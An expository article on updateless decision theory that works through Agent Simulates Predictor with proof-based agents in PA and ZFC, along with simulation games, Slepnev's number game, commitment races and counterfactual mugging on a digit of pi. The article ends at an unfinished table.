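Write □φ for "PA proves φ". The model depends on the following lemma.

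Let B be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that B finishes within some stated number of steps. Then ZFC has a short proof that

B() = 1 ↔ □(B() = 1).

The same holds with 2 in place of 1. "Short" means that the proof's length grows only with log N, because the proof contains N as a written number. Checking every proof of up to N symbols takes exponentially many steps, but a general argument about finite searches can bound the number of steps without going through them one by one.

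The two directions of the lemma have separate proofs.

- **From right to left.** ZFC proves that PA is sound. If PA proves that B returns 1, then B returns 1.
- **From left to right.** If B returns 1, it does so after a finite run. PA can check each step of that run, so PA proves that B returns 1.

The PA proof in the second direction may be enormous, since it follows the whole run. But ZFC only has to prove that this proof exists, which takes a few lines. A searcher with a small limit can therefore predict one with a large limit.

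### Case 1: the agent has the stronger axioms

The predictor searches through proofs in PA until one of them settles which action the agent takes. If that action is one-boxing, the predictor fills the box, and otherwise it leaves the box empty.

The agent searches the ZFC proofs of up to N symbols for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000. If there is none, it searches them again for $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. As soon as it finds a proof, it takes that action. If it finds none for any of these amounts, it two-boxes.

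For large enough N, the agent one-boxes and the box is full.

1. The agent's search is finite, so the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC has a short proof that agent() = 1 ↔ □(agent() = 1).
2. The right-hand side is the condition under which the predictor fills the box. ZFC therefore proves that the box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes. It follows that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000, and both proofs fit within N symbols.
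3. The search for $1,001,000 fails. If the agent found a proof that two-boxing leads to that sum, it would two-box at once, and ZFC could prove this by following the run. ZFC would then prove that the payoff is both $1,001,000 and $1,000. A proof that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000 would produce a similar contradiction.
4. In the search for $1,000,000, the agent cannot find a proof for two-boxing, for the same reason. It does find the one for one-boxing from step 2, and it one-boxes.
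5. The agent's run is finite, so PA proves that it one-boxes. The predictor finds that proof and fills the box.

The argument requires ZFC to be consistent, but the agent does not have to prove that it is. The agent also does not need to play chicken. It acts on the first implication it finds, which makes the premise of that implication true, so it cannot be misled by an implication that holds only because its premise is false.

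### Case 2: the predictor has the stronger axioms

Now the two sides swap systems. The predictor searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, and the agent searches PA proofs of any length. They otherwise follow the same rules, but this time the agent two-boxes and the box is empty.

1. The predictor's search is finite, so the lemma applies to the predictor. ZFC has a short proof that if the predictor fills the box, PA proves that the box is full, and that if the predictor leaves it empty, PA proves that it is empty.
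2. Suppose the box is full. PA then proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, so the agent's first search succeeds. The agent could only one-box by finding a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000. But PA also proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, so PA would prove that the agent does not one-box, and by one-boxing the agent would make that false. ZFC proves that PA is sound, which rules this out. The agent two-boxes.
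3. Suppose the box is empty. PA then proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000 and one-boxing to $0. If the agent found a proof of any other payoff for either action, it would take that action and PA would again have proved a falsehood. The first two searches therefore fail, the third finds two-boxing, and the agent two-boxes.
4. ZFC has now proved that the agent two-boxes whether the box is full or empty. The proof is short, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

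The two cases part at step 1, where the lemma applies to a different program.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC, up to N symbols | PA, any length |
| Predictor searches | PA, any length | ZFC, up to N symbols |
| The lemma applies to | the agent | the predictor |
| What the agent's system proves about the box | It is full exactly when the agent one-boxes | It is empty |
| Proved payoff of one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
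| Proved payoff of two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| What the agent receives | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In case 1, the agent cannot follow the predictor's search to its end, but it can prove that the search will reach the right answer, so it trusts the predictor instead of simulating it. In case 2, the agent directly proves what is in the box and uses that fact to evaluate both actions.

Playing chicken would not help in case 2. It works in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* because the prediction and the agent's choice are the same fact. In case 2 the predictor is a separate program that halts, so PA can prove the predictor's output without proving anything about what the agent will do.

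### Oracles on both sides

In Case 2, the agent has an oracle and the predictor has a length limit, and this mismatch might explain the result. The researcher Jessica Taylor had the idea for a version that has no N and gives the agent and the predictor oracles of different strengths.

A Π1 statement has the form "every number n has property P", where a program can check the property for each n in finite time. The consistency of PA is an example, because it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. A halting oracle can decide every Π1 statement. Let PA+Π1 be PA with all true Π1 statements added as axioms. Searching for proofs in this system requires a second-level oracle, which can decide whether programs that use a halting oracle will halt.

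The side with the stronger axioms now has a halting oracle for ZFC, and the other side has a second-level oracle for PA+Π1. The new lemma covers any statement φ built from Π1 statements using "and", "or" and "not". For each such φ, ZFC proves that φ is equivalent to the statement "PA+Π1 proves φ".

One direction again follows from soundness, which ZFC proves for PA+Π1. For the other, we rewrite φ as a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of Π1 statements and negated Π1 statements. If φ is true, at least one alternative is true. The Π1 statements in that alternative are true, so they are axioms of PA+Π1. Each Π1 statement it negates has a counterexample, and PA can prove the negation by checking that number. PA+Π1 therefore proves the alternative, and so proves φ.

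The action of an agent with a halting oracle for ZFC depends only on whether certain proofs exist, so "the agent one-boxes" is a statement of this kind. The rest of the argument is the same as before. The agent one-boxes if it has the stronger axioms and two-boxes if it has the stronger oracle. The argument also has a version at the other extreme, where both sides have finite limits and one limit is much higher than the other. The harm in case 2 therefore does not depend on the length limit or on infinite computing power.

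Stronger axioms do not, however, let a predictor foresee the behaviour of every agent. Modal UDT is an agent that searches for proofs of the highest payoff first and then works downwards. PA+100 extends PA with a hundred successive axioms, each stating that the system before it is consistent. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* argues that even this system cannot predict every modal UDT agent that reasons in PA. In case 2, the predictor succeeds because it can also use the lemma to work out what the agent can prove about the box.

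### Whether the agent has reason to trust the predictor

PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so in case 2 the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable. If ZFC were inconsistent, the predictor could find a proof of either action, and the content of the box would give the agent no evidence about its own choice. One could argue that this agent is right to two-box.

But an agent that merely doubted the predictor should be unable to prove what one-boxing leads to. In case 2, PA proves that one-boxing leads to $0 and does not prove that it leads to $1,000,000. If PA proved both, the agent could at least recognise the implications as empty. Instead, the agent gets a definite answer, which costs it the million.

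Trusting the predictor more would not help the agent either. If the agent added the consistency of ZFC to its axioms, it could still compute the prediction, would still find two-boxing worth $1,000 more, and so would still two-box. A predictor that proves only true statements could not have proved that the agent one-boxes, so the box would be empty.

In Slepnev's version, the predictor has an extra axiom. A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* called this an unfair "epistemic advantage" and pointed out that the agent could not have a matching axiom, because both systems would then be inconsistent. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Let S and T be two systems, each with an axiom stating that the other is consistent.

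1. If S were inconsistent, T could prove it by checking the proof of a contradiction in S.
2. T also has the axiom that S is consistent, so T would be inconsistent too.
3. S has the axiom that T is consistent. S can therefore carry out steps 1 and 2 and conclude that S itself is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, S is inconsistent. The same argument applies to T.

So no model of this kind can give both sides the advantage. That makes the asymmetry less arbitrary, though it doesn't show that real predictors have it.

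### Whether the predictor is a rock

Another early objection was that the predictor might as well be a rock with its prediction written on it. The agent can work out the prediction and hold it fixed, so the prediction does not depend on the agent's decision. The problem simply stipulates that the words on the rock are "two boxes" instead of "one box". An agent facing such a rock should take both boxes, and unsurprisingly receives only $1,000.

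Defenders of the problem reply that the predictor reaches its answer by reasoning about the agent. It observes that UDT1.1 does not ignore the results of calculations, that this agent has the computing power to simulate the predictor, and that the agent will two-box after doing so. It would reason differently about a different agent. The formal model supports this, because if the program "return 1" replaces the agent in case 2, ZFC has a very short proof that the program one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

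The objector can accept this and reply that it compares two separate problems, one where a UDT agent faces an empty box and one where a simpler program faces a full one. Problems can be constructed to give any reward to any agent, and this doesn't show what any of those agents should do. The relevant consequences are those for an agent that already exists and is part of its environment. A programmer deciding which agent to build and submit to the predictor does choose between the two outcomes, but the programmer's decision is different from the agent's.

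The disagreement is about what it means for the prediction to depend on the agent. In UDT's sense, the prediction doesn't depend on the agent, because the agent can derive it without first assuming anything about its own output. The two sides disagree about whether this is the right sense for making decisions, so appealing to UDT can't settle the question. Slepnev sided with Drescher and found it significant that a human like himself could win here while a UDT agent could not.

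The objection may also apply to the ordinary Newcomb's problem. There too, the prediction about any given program is a fixed mathematical fact, and UDT one-boxes because it has not yet derived that fact. If an agent that can calculate the prediction should treat it as independent of its choice, then whether one-boxing is rational depends on how much the agent has calculated. An objector can accept this, but UDT was supposed to stop the rational choice from depending on what the agent has observed, and it would be odd to welcome the same dependence on what it has calculated.

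In case 2, the predictor foresees the agent's choice, and the simulated predictor behaves the same way whatever the agent does. The predictor's output is correct, and PA can prove what that output is without first deriving the agent's action. This answers a related complaint, that the problem contradicts itself by assuming both.

### Whether the problem is fair

Newcomb's problem is fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* (2018), the forum contributor Chris Leong thought that Drescher's problem was not fair in this sense, because the predictor can foresee an agent's choice only if the agent's algorithm is below a certain level of complexity.

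Slepnev agreed that the problem did not seem fair in spirit. He had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. Drescher's problem does not translate into any of them. But none of these classes contains programs without oracles, and Slepnev had not found a class of fair problems that does.

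A comment on *Example decision theory problem* makes a stricter version of the complaint. In the commenter's framework, a decision theory takes a description of the world and produces a strategy, which maps observations to decisions. The world may respond only to the strategy, so a problem is ill-posed if its predictor examines the decision theory that produced the strategy.

The formal model is unfair in one respect. If two programs both return 1, but one is so convoluted that ZFC has no proof of this within N symbols, then in case 2 the simple program gets $1,000,000 and the convoluted one gets nothing. But the UDT agent loses for a different reason. It two-boxes and the predictor predicts this correctly, so the agent gets $1,000, as would any other program that predictably two-boxed.

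Dai questioned the purpose of the classification. He thought a problem was fair if it captured some aspect of a real one, and he understood Drescher's problem as a simplified bargaining problem. Leong answered that real problems can be unfair too. In some games, for example, the other players have a reason to eliminate a player who is known to be too rational. Dai accepted that defining a class of problems can help describe what a particular theory does, but he saw no reason to exclude a problem that looked solvable.

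They also disagreed about whether a theory could solve this problem without doing worse on others. Leong suspected that it could not. Dai replied that if one theory handles problems like this one and another handles the rest, a third could have the agent first work out which kind of problem it faces and then use the appropriate theory. The third theory would do well on both kinds, so such a theory ought to exist.

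Dai's construction relies heavily on the step in which the agent works out what kind of problem it faces, and that step is itself a calculation. In Drescher's problem, the agent has to complete this step without letting the prediction influence its choice, and the predictor has to be able to tell that the agent will do so. Leong later said he was drafting a similar approach, under which some rewards for an agent's internal workings would count as fair.

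### Finding a proof and using it

A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than a certain limit would leave it with only $1,000. The agent can find such a result, but existing versions of UDT have no rule for acting on it. The reply added that finding the long proof does no harm, because the agent could work out what is in the box, ignore that information, and one-box.

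Case 2 supports this. Imagine a program that simulates the predictor in full, stores the answer, never reads it and returns 1. ZFC has a short proof that this program one-boxes, because its output does not depend on the stored answer. The predictor fills the box, and the program collects $1,000,000 even though it has computed the prediction. In the limited predictor problem, by contrast, the program would lose the million by running past the deadline, whatever it returned.

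So UDT lacks a rule for when the agent should ignore a proof. The proof-based agent takes the action with the best proved payoff, wherever the proof came from, and has no concept of having thought enough. Slepnev traced the failure to what the agent can prove about itself. The agent cannot tell that it will use only a small part of its computing power before deciding, so it finds no proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to expect one-boxing.

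One suggestion was to let a proof refer to its own length. The agent and the predictor could then both prove that acting on a long proof yields $1,000 or nothing, and the agent would prefer to act on a short proof that yields $1,000,000. The person who suggested this was not sure it would work, and Slepnev's formal agent cannot use such proofs.

Nesov proposed a more definite rule in 2012. He assumed that the predictor tries to prove that the agent one-boxes, and predicts two-boxing if it can't find a proof. The agent looks for a proof that the predictor predicted one-boxing, stopping after a limited number of steps. If it finds a proof, it two-boxes.

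The agent never carries out its threat to two-box if the predictor's proofs are sound. If the agent proved, during the steps the threat covers, that the predictor predicts one-boxing, it would two-box, and the predictor would have proved something false. So the agent cannot prove this during those steps. It may still be able to prove the conditional statement "if I one-box, the predictor predicts one-boxing". If the agent proves this conditional early and acts on it, it may also be simple enough for the predictor to understand.

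Dai doubted that this could work. If the predictor outputs "one box", its run amounts to a proof of that fact, with a length proportional to the running time. An agent that searches all proofs up to a large enough length must find it. Nesov replied that the agent would decide long before it reached proofs of that length, since the protected steps are very few compared with the number it could perform. He listed as an open problem a formal proof that both sides arrive at one-boxing.

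### Repeated play

An agent that meets the same predictor many times can learn from experience that one-boxing pays. A participant in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* used this to defend the fairness of Drescher's problem. In the participant's example, the agent and the predictor play many rounds, and both know what happened in all the earlier ones. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that estimates the probability of mathematical statements and improves with time. If the agent's actions follow some policy, the predictor will eventually learn that policy, whatever source code produces it, and only the policy will then affect the payoff.

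How much the agent benefits depends on how much it cares about later rounds. Suppose, as a simple case, that the predictor expects the agent to do what it did last time. One-boxing now costs $1,000 and puts $1,000,000 in the next box. If the agent values a dollar in the next round at d dollars now, one-boxing pays when

1,000,000 · d > 1,000,

which means that d must be greater than 0.001. An agent that discounts the future more steeply than that will two-box.

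Two researchers disagreed about whether such an agent is making a mistake. One argued that it is not, because the agent prefers an immediate gain to a larger one later, so two-boxing serves its values. If the agent could commit itself in a way the predictor could see, it would do so.

The other accepted this for a predictor whose first guess is fixed or random, but not for one that can study the agent's source code before the first round. That predictor may be right from the start, in which case an agent disposed to one-box would earn more in the first round, the round a steeply discounting agent cares about most. Such an agent wouldn't prefer the smaller sum, so discounting can't explain why it two-boxes.

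The defender of two-boxing doubted that the predictor could be reliable in the first round if the agent had far more computing power, since the agent could simulate the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicted. The critic answered that the agent could make itself unpredictable this way but would gain nothing by it. The defender also asked how the agent would know that the predictor was right from the start. The agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another, and would then also learn that one-boxing makes them fill the box.

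The agent faces a further difficulty if it knows which round is last. Suppose there are ten rounds, and the predictor fills the box in the first round and then copies the agent's previous action. The agent has a reason to one-box in the first nine rounds, and can then two-box in the last and collect $10,001,000 in all. But a predictor that reads the agent's code can foresee that it will two-box in the last round, and leaves that round's box empty whatever the agent does in the ninth. One-boxing in the ninth round then gains the agent nothing, and the same reasoning works backwards to the first round. The agent two-boxes in every round and earns $10,000, while an agent that predictably one-boxed throughout would earn $10,000,000.

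The defender of two-boxing described a learning agent that avoids the trap when the game goes on long enough and the agent discounts the future only slightly. In each round, the predictor sees the agent's state and simulates the agent from there. The prediction is correct unless the agent runs a program that needs more computation than the predictor can simulate, in which case the predictor might assume that the agent two-boxes. The agent can learn that if it runs no such programs and one-boxes, the box will be full. This rule guarantees $1,000,000 a round. The agent might also learn exactly how the prediction depends on its own state, but that rule guarantees only $1,000 because it does not specify what the state will be. If the agent cannot exploit the predictor, it will come to favour the first rule and one-box.

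This works because the agent treats running a program as an action with consequences. It can learn from experience that simulating the predictor makes it lose the million, a fact UDT cannot represent.

The critic proposed that an agent that plays only once should practise before deciding. The agent would spend the first part of its thinking time on smaller, randomly chosen problems of the same kind, in which two programs exchange source code and then play. It would try only to maximise its score in each problem, but it could still notice that deciding early earns more in some of them, because a slower predictor can see the decision being made. The agent might notice this in time to one-box in the real problem. If it noticed too late, two-boxing would probably be its best option.

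## Two players with unequal computing time

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has no stake in the outcome. Replacing it with an agent that has its own payoff turns the problem into a two-player game, in which one player's extra computing time can leave both players worse off.

### The unintentional simulation problem

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs, with A's first:

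| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one more than cooperating. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Two UDT agents with the same code and the same budget of ticks cooperate. Each must assume that the other's program makes the same choice as its own, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

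In a January 2011 message, which he reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai gave unequal computing time to two agents that run UDT1 or UDT1.1 and play the game once. A must decide within 10^100 ticks, while B has 3^^^3, a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. B can therefore easily run A's program to its end. Both players know both budgets, and each knows that the other knows them.

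Let q1 be the probability that A cooperates if B cooperates, and q2 the probability that A cooperates if B defects. For B, cooperating is worth 2·q1 and defecting is worth 1 + 2·q2, so B cooperates when

q1 − q2 > 1/2.

Drescher's problem requires a much weaker link than this, since a difference of 0.001 is enough there. An opponent that matches B's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise still meets the condition, because cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. If the opponent matches only 75% of the time, cooperating and defecting are worth the same.

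With its enormous budget, B reasons as follows.

1. B works out what would follow from each of its two moves. The world program contains A's program, and one way to find out what A does is to run it.
2. A has to answer within 10^100 ticks, so the run ends and gives B a definite move.
3. For B's mathematical intuition, q1 and q2 are now both 0 or both 1. Their difference is 0.
4. B defects.

A cannot run B's program, but it knows B's decision theory and budget, so it can anticipate these four steps. It concludes that B will defect whatever A does. A therefore defects too, since that earns it 1 and cooperating would earn it nothing, and each player gets 1 instead of 2.

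Dai calls the simulation unintentional because B discovers A's move while examining its own options, without setting out to do so. If B had only as much computing time as A, it could not have finished the simulation, and both players would have earned 2.

Dai had already raised the difficulty in 2009, in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In his version, A moves first and B sees the move before choosing. Seeing the move does not harm a UDT agent, and the link between the two choices disappears only when B calculates A's move itself.

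One participant suggested that A's move might depend on B's, in which case simulating A would not give B a definite answer. Dai replied that B can keep simulating A until A runs out of ticks and has to output something. The participant then asked why B would run a simulation that leads to mutual defection. In Dai's formulation, B has no choice, because the mathematical intuition determines how B calculates, and UDT does not optimise that part.

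A ban on simulating other players would not be a good general rule either. As Dai pointed out, a rock-paper-scissors player who can compute the opponent's move should do so. In 2011 he proposed that both players turn themselves into a shared program, K, and he developed this idea into a theory called UDT2.

### Slepnev's number game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which the player with more computing power loses and the other gains. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives its own number in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing.

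The agent can simulate the human completely. The human does not know how UDT works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. If the human writes 9, the agent will presumably foresee this and write 1, so the human writes 9.

The agent in Soares and Fallenstein's paper searches for proofs starting with the best outcome and working down, as modal UDT does. It has simulated the human, so it can prove that writing 1 earns $1 and that every other number earns nothing. It finds no proof that any number earns more than $1, so it writes 1 and the human gets $9.

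The agent's best reply to any number m is 10 − m, so a human who can count on that reply decides how to divide the money. The human writes 9 rather than 10 because the agent would get nothing against a 10 whatever it wrote, and would therefore have no reason to write 0.

Two copies of the agent would get $5 each, since identical programs write the same number and 5 is the highest number both can write and still be paid. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the human, who cannot predict the agent in detail but reasons correctly about it, has a kind of "epistemic high ground". They find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

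*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post about this game, reduces the range to 0 to 3. If we leave out 0 and 3, the payoffs are as follows, with the human's first:

| | Agent writes 1 | Agent writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writes 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Human writes 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The prediction does not have to be perfect. Suppose the agent foresees the human's number with probability p and writes the best reply to the number it expects. Writing 2 earns the human 2p on average, and writing 1 always earns 1, so the human should write 2 whenever p is above one half.

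Commenters pointed out that this game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, despite the post's title. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who is sure the other will defect should defect too, but in this game a player who is sure the other will write 2 should write 1. The game is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. One commenter observed that God would lose at Chicken, because God would foresee that the other driver was not going to swerve, and another said that a rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent opponent.

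The difference matters because mutual defection is the only stable outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while any division of the full $10 is stable in the number game, since neither player can gain by changing its number alone. When the human writes 9 and the agent writes 1, the pair still receives the full $10, so the human gains whatever the agent loses.

A sceptic in the same discussion found nothing mysterious here, and argued that the result is the same without a powerful predictor if one player writes down a number, shows it to the other and leaves the room.

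This is true of an agent that updates on what it sees, but not of UDT1.1, which does not update on seeing the human's number, just as it does not update on seeing inside a transparent box in Newcomb's problem. If the human can foresee UDT1.1's policy, its best policy is to write 9 whatever the human has written, because the human would then write 1. As in Drescher's problem, this does not protect UDT1.1 when it has calculated the number itself instead of seeing it.

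### The piece of cardboard

In 2009 Dai described a game in which a simple program beats more sophisticated ones. Omega has two AIs that run Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). TDT tells an agent to choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it implements. You submit a third AI, and Omega's AIs receive its source code. Each AI then plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against one of the other two, without knowing which. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

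Suppose you submit an AI that runs causal decision theory and always defects. Each of Omega's AIs has an even chance of facing it. If they cooperate, they get 5 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.5. If they defect, every opponent defects too, and they get 1. So they cooperate, and your AI earns 6. A TDT program in its place would have earned 5.

Yudkowsky replied that Dai had in effect given each TDT agent some chance of playing against a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. TDT agents can reasonably keep cooperating if that chance is low enough, and with these payoffs cooperating earns them more when it is below 80%. Sometimes coming out ahead does not make the cardboard more rational, just as a card marked "one box" is not more rational than an agent that follows causal decision theory, even though it does better in Newcomb's problem. The relevant question is who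 wrote "one box" on the card and why they did not write something else.

If nobody chose the message, the cardboard does go first, because its move does not depend on how anyone will respond and others can only adapt to it. The drawback is that it cannot adapt to anything. But someone who writes "D" because they expect TDT agents to cooperate has already taken those agents' response into account. Yudkowsky thought that such a person could not then claim that the card went first because it was only a card.

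The TDT agents could also respond by defecting whenever someone submits a program that always defects, so that nobody has a reason to submit one. Dai answered that an agent could rewrite itself to look exactly like a program that had always run causal decision theory, so the others could not single it out. Another participant replied that the disguise would not stop the others from suspecting a plot. If many agents used this disguise, programs that had always defected would also lose credibility.

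The argument applies most directly to the number game. If the human's 9 were written on a rock and nobody had chosen it, the agent would be right to write 1 and take the dollar. But the human chose 9 because of how the agent would respond. If the human had expected the agent to write 5 in every case, the human would have written 5. So the agent's way of responding helped produce the 9, and the human did not go first in Yudkowsky's sense. UDT misses this dependence, as it does in Drescher's problem.

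Recognising the dependence may still not help this agent. The human knows only that UDT agents are powerful predictors, and has not examined this one's code. If the agent writes 5 in protest, the human's number is still 9 and both get nothing. Writing 5 makes sense only if the agent's choice is also the choice of the other UDT agents whose reputation the human relied on, or if future opponents will learn about it.

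In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B's ability to simulate does no harm when its opponent is just a card with a move written on it. B defects against a card marked "defect" and gets 1, the most it can get, and it gets 3 against a card marked "cooperate". The harm occurs only because A reasons about B before choosing, so by Yudkowsky's argument A does not go first either.

But A defects to avoid being exploited, not to exploit B, and gets less than it would from mutual cooperation. Telling B that an agent chose A's move doesn't help, because B can still calculate the move, and defecting then gives B a payoff one higher than cooperating. Yudkowsky explains why B should not treat A's move as independent of B's own reasoning, but he gives B no other way to calculate. He acknowledged that his theory had no complete account of "logical ordering" and considered this the key issue.

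B could do well by running A's program and copying its move. If A can prove that B follows this rule, A knows that cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, so it cooperates. B's simulation then shows that A cooperates, so B cooperates too and both get 2. The same simulation as before now helps B. However, B has to adopt the rule before it learns the result, because once it knows that A cooperates, defecting would earn it 3.

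### Commitment races

An agent that understands this has a reason to bind itself early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, a post from August 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo describes what can happen when several agents have this reason at once. He considers agents that judge each action only by its expected consequences and do not care how their present options came about. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the other side to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it is worried enough about its reputation.

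Among agents like this, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve or crash. Committing first also helps when two agents divide a sum of money. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has done.

Which player moves "first" depends on what each knows about the other's choice when it fixes its own, not on clock time. According to Kokotajlo, each agent learns about the others along its own subjective timeline, and at any point it gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. In the number game, the human would move first even if the agent wrote its 1 on Monday and the human wrote the 9 on Tuesday, because the agent's number depended on the human's, which it had already calculated.

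That order can change if the players choose rules instead of numbers. The human's choice of 9 depends on how the agent responds to a 9. If the agent fixed its response in advance and the human could learn it, the response would come first and the human would adapt to it. But the human could also adopt a rule for dealing with agents that fix their responses, and the agent could adopt a rule for dealing with humans who do that. The rules of the game don't determine where this should stop. In 2009, Yudkowsky called the question of who acts first an open problem and compared the problem to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in Chicken.

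Both sides can also commit without knowing what the other has done. If the human and the agent each commit to 9, they both get nothing, just as two drivers playing chicken crash if both throw out their steering wheels.

Even agents that want only a fair share can end up this way. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

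In Slepnev's game both definitions recommend $5 each. Now suppose one player can use no more than $5. The product of the gains is still largest at $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each player could have received, so it gives the limited player $3.33 and the other $6.67. If the limited player insists on $5 and the other on $6.67, each believing the other is being unreasonable, their demands add up to $11.67 and they get nothing.

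Kokotajlo argues that the race itself keeps even capable agents from thinking long enough to foresee this and choose better commitments. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing earlier, when it knows less. They also have a reason to keep thinking, since an ill-considered commitment can be disastrous. It is uncertain how these two motives balance, and Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would turn out to be a big problem.

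Kokotajlo considers the race especially dangerous for agents that become logically updateless, which means choosing as if they had not yet learned the results of certain calculations. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once. An agent that does it early avoids being pressured by what it would later calculate about others, but it also gives up some of the benefit of that knowledge. Kokotajlo recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had not been able to bind himself.

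The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, a potentially fatal flaw was reported by its author, who now claims only that the method could keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

The number game shows one limit of committing before simulating. An agent that commits to 5 can get $5 if the human knows about the commitment. If the human has heard only that the agent is a powerful predictor, the human still writes 9, and the agent's commitment leaves both with nothing.

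## Bets on a mathematical fact the agent has time to compute

In the cases so far, calculating what a predictor or another player had done harmed the agent. Calculating a digit of pi can also change an agent's choice, even though the digit does not depend on anyone's reasoning about the agent.

### The bet with a coin

The bet with a coin is counterfactual mugging, which Dai used to illustrate UDT. In Nesov's original version, from *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega asks for $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that it predicts would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

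½ · (−100) + ½ · 10,000 = 4,950

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Once the coin has landed tails, paying looks absurd because the agent loses $100 and gets nothing in return. An agent that knew about the bet in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay. But Nesov's agent first hears of the bet when Omega asks for the money, and it will never meet Omega again. UDT pays anyway because it still weighs both outcomes of the coin flip.

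A symmetrical version gives the agent a reason to pay that does not rely on averaging over the coin's two outcomes. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that pays in both cases is certain to gain $9,900, while one that cares only about the outcome it has seen refuses and gets nothing. In Nesov's bet, by contrast, an agent that sees tails and pays ends up $100 poorer, so it has to care about an outcome that did not happen in order to pay.

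Commenters on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, which gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused Omega. If the agent meets this predictor with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950 · (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 · p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. A UDT agent doesn't update on meeting Omega, so it still has to weigh both predictors. It pays because its starting beliefs make Omega much more likely than the second predictor.

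### The bet with a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, Omega pays $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the money.

Let q be the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition, M, gives to an even digit. Paying is worth

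10,000 · (1 − q) − 100 · q,

so the agent pays if q is below about 0.99. After a short deliberation, M knows nothing about the digit and sets q at one half. Paying is worth $4,950, as with the coin, and the agent pays. After a longer deliberation, M has calculated the digit and q is 1. Paying now loses $100, so the agent refuses. It has the same preferences and the same starting beliefs in both cases.

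A UDT agent ignores what Omega tells it about the digit, and rules out an outcome as mathematically impossible only if its own calculations show this. Dai drew this distinction in the exchange that led to Nesov's post, *In UDT, no Bayesian updating occurs, and in particular, you don't update*.

When the digit is even, an agent that calculates it keeps its $100 and does better than an agent that pays. Calculating does worse only across many digits. Nesov suggested treating the position of the digit as random, which makes the bet equivalent to a coin toss. Over 1,000 bets, with about half the digits even, an agent that always pays earns about $4.95 million. An agent that calculates every digit earns nothing if Omega concludes on the odd digits that it would have refused to pay.

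### How Omega tests the agent

It is not obvious how Omega could reach that conclusion. If the digit is odd, an agent that calculates it correctly never gets an even result, so Omega cannot observe how the agent responds to one.

Omega could tell a simulated copy of the agent that the digit is even. This test has a definite result, because Omega runs the agent's real code on a particular input. But the copy can check the claim and find that the digit is odd. It then knows it is in Omega's test, where paying costs nothing and earns $10,000, so it pays. Dai argued on these grounds that an agent should use its own calculation. Such an agent refuses to pay when the digit is even and still collects the reward when the digit is odd.

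Nesov answered that he meant a different test. In his version, Omega edits the agent's program so that the subroutine for calculating the digit returns an even number, and runs the rest unchanged. The edited program concludes that the digit is even and refuses, so the agent gets nothing.

| Agent and test | Digit is even | Digit is odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
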